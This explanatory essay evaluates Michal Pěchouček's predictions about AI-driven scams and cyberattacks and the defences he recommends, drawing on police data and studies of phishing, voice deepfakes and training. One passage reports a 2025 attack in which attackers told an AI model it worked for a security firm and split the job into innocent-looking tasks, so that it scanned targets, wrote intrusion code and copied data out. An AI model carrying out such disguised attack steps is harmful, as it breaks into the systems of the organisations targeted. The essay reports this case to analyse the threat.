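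The police don't mention AI in their descriptions of these crimes. According to Policie ČR's *Čelíme rekordnímu nárůstu kyberpodvodů* (2026), calls from fake bankers and fake police officers are the fastest-growing form of attack, with an average loss of CZK 744,000 (roughly $36,000). A call can last 12 hours, with several people taking turns and music playing during the breaks. The callers frighten the victim, forbid them to tell anyone and direct them to move money to a "safe account". In another warning, Policie ČR said the method had long been much the same and only the details changed. One of those details is a photograph of a fake service card, which a criminal could now make with AI, though the police don't suggest that this is happening.

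Denmark has a similar problem. *Scammers' favorite trick* (2026), from the Danish financial workers' union Finansforbundet, describes fake bank and police calls in which scammers often need only a phone, a friendly voice and manipulation. A 12-hour call by a team of people is expensive, and the gangs would have little reason to keep paying for that labour if AI had already made it unnecessary.

Other authorities give AI a larger role. In *Online financial frauds and scams in an AI world* (2026), the European Banking Authority warns consumers that AI is making fraud more convincing than ever. INTERPOL found that reported fraud rose by almost 70 percent in Europe in 2025 and expects AI to drive further growth, according to the Irish Examiner's *Interpol*. But that expectation is another forecast, and the 70 percent covers fraud of every kind. Benda (2026) stayed closer to the evidence in July,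 telling the US Senate's aging committee that the infrastructure for these crimes already exists and that criminals are adding generative AI to it.

Heiding and colleagues found that phishing emails automated with AI got as many clicks as those by human experts. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collected 1,436 ratings of AI-written phishing emails with four levels of personalisation. Participants said they would open the link in 36.9 percent of cases. The most personalised emails scored 7.6 points higher for convincingness on a 100-point scale than the least personalised, and each extra level raised the odds of choosing the link by an estimated 28 percent. These results support Pěchouček's argument that personal data helps, but the effect was moderate. The participants were also judging emails in a study and had nothing to lose. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) likewise measured how suspicious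 emails looked, because sending personalised attacks to real targets raises serious ethical concerns.

### AI-run break-ins

Pěchouček's claim that AI would add little to malicious software has fared differently from his claim about deception. In March 2023 he told CXOTalk that his labs had used ChatGPT to generate malicious code, but he questioned whether criminals needed ChatGPT for this. He said they had been able to generate such code with scripts for 15 years, and that writing it was only a small part of their business.

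Gen Digital's researchers reached a similar conclusion that August, while he was still technology chief. The code they got from language models often failed, and finding the errors took expertise. They had not seen a model invent a new way of infecting a computer. But they limited their judgement to generative AI "as it stands now" and warned that models without safety filters could change this quickly. Pěchouček, Somol and colleagues also called the situation temporary in a later white paper.

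In a May 2026 interview, Pěchouček warned of attacks by undemocratic regimes such as North Korea, in a world where attack is cheap and defence increasingly expensive, according to a summary by the Czech Technical University (2026). He added that systems such as Anthropic's Mythos could already find weaknesses in any network on their own. In July, the university quotes him as telling E15 that he had long warned AI would one day be able to commit a cyberattack, "and now it is happening". He gave no example in that interview.

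Pěchouček's claim about "any network" went further than the UK government's test results at the time. A Mythos model had become the first to beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network only that April. His claim looks more plausible after the institute's December 2026 report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed, GPT-6.2 Astra at a median cost of $168. However, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A criminal would face different obstacles, including obtaining such a model without its safeguards.

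Deloitte's *Trust under Pressure* describes a real attack from 2025 in which the attackers told an AI model that it was working for a legitimate security firm and split the job into small, innocent-looking tasks. The model scanned about 30 targets, wrote code to break in and copied data out. This supports Pěchouček's claim that such attacks are happening "now", though one operation can't show how common they are.

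Europol gives a more restrained account of everyday crime. It calls AI that plans and carries out operations by itself "a developing driver for crime", and describes fraudsters using AI for coding help, call-centre scripts and voice chatbots that screen potential victims before a person takes over. In the FBI's data for 2025, only 42 malware complaints and 16 ransomware complaints mention AI. These counts may be too low, because someone whose files have been locked can't know whether AI wrote the software.

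The 2023 claim fairly described the technical limits of the models available then, but models improved much faster than it implied. The August 2023 paper has held up best because it stated what might change its conclusion.

### From one click to slow manipulation

Pěchouček also told CXOTalk that attackers would move from scams that need "just one click" to changing how people think. They might, for example, steer people between echo chambers to make them easier to deceive later. He was predicting both that scams would take longer and that criminals would prepare victims by shifting their opinions.

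Long scams bring in the most money. In cryptocurrency investment fraud, criminals typically build trust before asking for large sums. The FBI recorded $7.2 billion in losses from this fraud in 2025, or about $117,000 per complaint, compared with about $1,100 for phishing. Complaints about it rose 48 percent in a year. But phishing was still the most common complaint, with 191,561 reports, so long scams have not replaced quick ones.

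Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuading people to donate to charity is different from defrauding them, but it takes a similar skill.

The second idea has fared worse. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

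Time and secrecy alone therefore don't make persuasion stronger. The covert chatbot could argue only when its subject came up, while the open one had the user's full attention. Romance scammers have that attention for weeks, and although they hide who they are, they make their requests directly to someone who has come to trust them. In Gressel and colleagues' experiment, an AI agent won such trust from almost half the volunteers within a week. That is good evidence for Pěchouček's forecast of longer scams, but it gives little support to his idea that criminals would first try to influence people's opinions.

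## What defences does he advise, and do they work?

Pěchouček has mostly argued for helping people cope with deception rather than filtering it out before they see it. He told CXOTalk that it was wrong to expect technology firms to build a "manipulation firewall", a browser tool that hides fake news. He said that nobody could build one, that it would reduce his own "mental fitness", and that he wanted to keep the right to decide which news to believe. *SXSW 2023* (2023), Avast's account of a talk he gave with the chess champion Garry Kasparov, attributes the same view to both men.

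He has held to this since leaving Gen. According to the Czech Technical University, he told the Czech magazine Hrot in May 2026 that the biggest danger from AI was people gradually losing the ability to make their own decisions. In July he told E15 that he had come to think working with people did more for society's resilience than relying on technology, and that this was one reason he returned to academia. He now runs a university, so he has a professional interest in education, as he had in security software at Gen.

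Pěchouček's argument against a firewall is stronger for news than for fraud. Someone may want to read a dubious story and judge it for themselves, but nobody benefits from seeing a fake bank login page, and Gen's software blocks such pages automatically. He nevertheless extended the argument to scams when he told Forbes that a firewall couldn't be built against "cognitive threats" (Paris, 2023). Although no filter will catch every scam, an imperfect one can still stop many.

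### Everyday precautions

"It comes down to the consumer making the right decision", he said in the same article. He advised people to check that the sender's address matches the supposed sender, avoid clicking links or downloading PDFs, never reuse passwords and share less on social media. He also told CXOTalk that people should use a password manager and ask companies to delete their personal data.

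Checking the sender's address exposes a criminal who writes from a made-up domain. It fails when the message comes from a friend's hijacked account, and Pěchouček himself lists a stolen identity as one of the three ingredients of a cognitive attack. Phone numbers are no more reliable. Šlerka reports that when scammers called Sharon Brightwell with an imitation of her daughter's voice, her phone displayed her daughter's number.

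A password manager is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the user's suspicion. It normally offers a saved password only at the web address where the user saved it, so a fake bank page won't receive it unless the user copies it in by hand. It can't help someone who has decided to send money. The advice also conflicts somewhat with Pěchouček's view of how private data should be stored. Just before giving it, he had called large central stores of private data "the wrong design of the Internet", in reply to Krigsman's mention of the breach at LastPass, which makes a password manager. Many password managers keep customers' data in such a store, though encrypted.

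Sharing less gives criminals less information to use, but it doesn't remove what is already public. Heiding and colleagues' tool built an accurate profile of most of its targets from a web search. The advice may be more useful to people who have no online profile yet. The Czech data protection office, ÚOOÚ, tells parents to severely limit how much of their children's data they share, because the data can stay online permanently and automated systems may use it.

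Somol, Pěchouček and their colleagues no longer advise people to look for grammar mistakes and odd phrasing. They wrote that experts used to give this advice, but that the situation was now "nearly reversed". *Online finanční podvody ve světě s umělou inteligencí*, a 2025 leaflet from the European Banking Authority and two other EU regulators, still lists spelling mistakes as a warning sign, with a caution that AI can hide them. Both positions are reasonable, because bad Czech in a message from a bank is still suspicious even though good Czech no longer shows that the message is genuine.

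### Checking by another route

At the end of 2023, Pěchouček predicted that deepfakes would force companies to verify requests through a second channel, either in person or by a secured phone call. The EU leaflet similarly advises families to call a relative back on a known number, or to agree on a secret word to use if a familiar voice urgently asks for money.

This works against even a perfect imitation, because it doesn't require anyone to recognise a fake. A criminal can make a phone display the daughter's number, but someone who hangs up and dials that number will normally reach the daughter. However, the person receiving the request has to choose the channel for the check. At Arup, the criminals controlled the video call that seemed to confirm their first message. Checking with a friend over WhatsApp also fails if the friend's WhatsApp account has been hijacked.

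The check also works only if there is a real person or organisation to contact. Someone who has met a suitor online has no independent number for him, and a fake investment adviser will answer the phone. Business email compromise, where calling back should help most, made up about 15 percent of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, while investment fraud made up 41 percent. For investment fraud, the leaflet advises checking whether the firm appears in a regulator's register or warning list, which serves the same purpose as calling back.

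### Can people hear a fake?

Calling back would matter less if people could recognise a cloned voice. In *Assessing the Human Ability to Recognize Synthetic Speech*, a bachelor's thesis at Brno University of Technology, Prudký (2023) tested whether people notice one when they aren't expecting it. He told 31 people that he was studying how user-friendly voice messages were, and played "two truths and a lie" with them by voice message. One of his messages was a pre-made deepfake of his own voice.

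Nobody reacted to the deepfake message. In a questionnaire afterwards, only one person described noticing anything specific to a deepfake. But when Prudký revealed the deception and asked which message was fake, 30 of the 31 included the right one in their answer, so they could hear the difference but hadn't been listening for it. The game gave them little reason to be suspicious, and Prudký acknowledged that people might be more careful in a conversation about money.

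*Hello, It's Me* (2021) had already found something similar in interviews where one of the interviewers had a synthetic voice. No participant showed suspicion at the time, but four said afterwards that they had had doubts. Some had kept quiet out of politeness, or because the other interviewer was obviously human. A scammer can exploit the same reluctance. This is another reason for companies to make call-backs routine, so that employees can check a request without accusing the boss of being a fake.

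People who know they are being tested do better, but still make many mistakes. In the largest listening study so far, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online game. Players identified 71 percent of the fakes, almost the same as in a 2021 study, but only 61 percent of those made with commercial systems. They correctly accepted 64 percent of the real recordings, down from 73 percent in the earlier study. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more distrustful of real voices. The two studies used different recordings, which may explain part of the decline, but the decline fits Pěchouček's worry, reported by Paris, that people might start to question everything.

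The software that Müller and Choong ran alongside the players was right 94.5 percent of the time. Because most voice messages are genuine, it would still raise more false alarms than correct ones in everyday use. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 messages are fake, and that the software is equally accurate on real and fake ones. It would catch nine or ten of the fakes and wrongly flag about 54 real messages. The players would catch seven and wrongly doubt about 355. The software's accuracy fell to about 84 percent on voices from two of the newer kinds of system, and Müller and Choong warn that detectors often do poorly on systems that are new to them.

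In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic but much smaller test. They played 22 people short openings of scam calls, half read by humans and half by AI voices. The listeners identified the voices correctly only 37.5 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, but the AI voices had these too.

Several studies reviewed in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) found that untrained people are close to guessing when they judge high-quality fake faces in pictures. They may do better with video. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people judged clips that AI had partly altered or fully generated, and their 75 percent accuracy beat every automated detector tested. Neither people nor software can be relied on to catch the fakes that the other misses.

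### Does training help?

Pěchouček's emphasis on resilience assumes that people can learn it. Of the ways to teach it, researchers have tested workplace phishing training best, with discouraging results. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of a Californian health system. Over eight months in 2023, the employees received ten different simulated phishing emails. Those who clicked saw either a training page or, in the control group, an ordinary error message.

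Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2 percent. People ended over half of the training sessions within ten seconds and completed fewer than a quarter. Employees who finished an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The choice of email mattered far more than the training. Some lures worked on 1 or 2 percent of recipients and others on over 30 percent. A criminal who uses cheap AI-generated text to test many versions of an email, as Pěchouček feared, could therefore gain much more from a better lure than an employer gains from this kind of training.

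Poor training may even backfire. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns at an American university between 2016 and 2020. They estimate that clicking on one email and seeing the lesson made people 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next. One explanation is that people learned clicking had no consequences. The effect largely disappeared when the lesson urged people to report suspicious messages or explained how the email had exploited emotions or mental shortcuts.

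Pěchouček also wants broader education than these lessons. According to the Czech Technical University, he calls mathematics the best medicine against disinformation and AI's pitfalls, says reading is essential too, and wants schools to teach people to resist algorithmic manipulation. He also signed a petition for restrictions on smartphones in schools, arguing that they take up time children could spend creatively. The phishing trials tested short lessons given after a click, which is a poor test of years of schooling. But they show that it is risky to assume knowledge changes behaviour, and being good at mathematics doesn't obviously help someone who believes a scammer's claim that their daughter has had a car accident.

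Building people's confidence may work better than teaching them about scams. *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately* (2026) cites a study of migrant workers in which more exposure to scam-prevention messages didn't improve their ability to judge risk. Being less afraid and more confident in their ability to respond did improve their prevention skills. This is fairly close to what Pěchouček means by resilience.

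### Tools that explain the danger

In 2023 Pěchouček thought security software should no longer run unseen in the background. He wanted "companion tools" that would explain what was going on in a message and reward people for being careful. According to Lamb-Hall, he was already talking about keeping users invested in their own security in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

He also gave CXOTalk a reason to doubt the idea. His team had built tools to explain how apps and websites affect privacy, but he said users were not ready to act on the information. Most either didn't care or switched to a more private service. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) reports a similar problem with warnings. Thirty people who received a single warning during a simulated phone scam were not significantly more suspicious than 30 who received none. A study that small could easily miss a modest benefit, but the result gives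 little support to the idea that one alert can make people doubt a skilled caller.

Gen's current products partly follow Pěchouček's approach. Scam Guardian covers texts, calls and emails on phones. Deepfake Guard analyses the sound in online videos and warns the viewer. Gen launched Deepfake Guard in February 2026, well after Pěchouček had left. Gen's product chief, Leena Elias, said at the launch that it would help people "make safer decisions in the moment".

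Deepfake Guard runs automatically by default only on newer PCs with AI chips. According to Gen's small print, automatic detection is off by default on other powerful PCs, and owners of cheaper ones have to install the feature and start each check themselves. Relying on manual checks undermines the purpose, because someone suspicious enough to start one has already done the hardest part. The launch announcement lists independent laboratories that have certified Avast but gives no detection or false-alarm rate for Deepfake Guard. Customers need both rates to judge how much to trust a warning or the absence of one.

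### Signed media and personal wallets

Pěchouček suggested to Forbes that people might one day verify media through encrypted metadata. This is close to content provenance, in which a camera or editing program computes a digital fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can then check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Somol and colleagues cite.

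A valid signature can show that a video came from a particular broadcaster, but a missing one shows very little, because most genuine files have none and copying or uploading a file often removes it. Scammers can leave their videos unsigned, and a live phone call has no file to check. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form, and requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. Lawmakers originally set August 2026 as the starting date. Labels will help people who deal with honest publishers, but fraudsters are unlikely to comply.

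He also wanted people to keep their personal data in a secure digital wallet. A company could check the fact it needed, such as a customer's age, without storing a copy. EU law requires member states to offer a similar digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. If widely used, these wallets would leave less data for thieves to steal from company databases. But they wouldn't remove what people post about themselves, and a scammer could still talk someone into approving a request.

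### Who should carry the risk?

Kasparov told Forbes that criminals are lazy, and that if people improve their defences a little, "they'll move on". They may well move on to someone else, in which case a careful person avoids a loss without reducing the total. A platform that removes a fraudulent advertisement, by contrast, protects everyone who would have seen it. AI also makes text easy to produce, so criminals have less reason to be choosy about their targets.

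Banks can slow a payment down when a frightened customer can't. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) finds that urgency was the clearest trigger for paying job scammers, and proposes experiments with cooling-off periods. Delays might be especially useful against scammers in Czechia who pose as bankers or police officers, but they would also hold up some legitimate payments. Nobody has yet shown in such an experiment how many scams they would stop.

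Several governments have gone further and moved some of the losses away from victims. Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. This gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that launder stolen money. Since December 2024, Singapore has made banks and telephone companies pay for some phishing losses if they neglected specified duties, but not if victims authorised the payment themselves. Australia passed a law in 2025 that allows the government to impose anti-scam duties on banks, telephone companies and platforms.

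In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed that banks should refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank. Platforms would have to compensate the banks if they knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it. Those terms would cover many of the fake-banker calls that worry the Czech police.

The usual objection is that people who expect a refund will be less careful. The British rules try to address this by letting firms refuse grossly negligent customers, unless they were vulnerable, and deduct a small amount from each claim. Pěchouček's concern about autonomy is harder to answer, since a bank that blocks a payment overrules an adult's decision about their own money. But someone whom callers have frightened for hours is hardly deciding freely, and a delay may give them a chance to reconsider without the scammers on the line.
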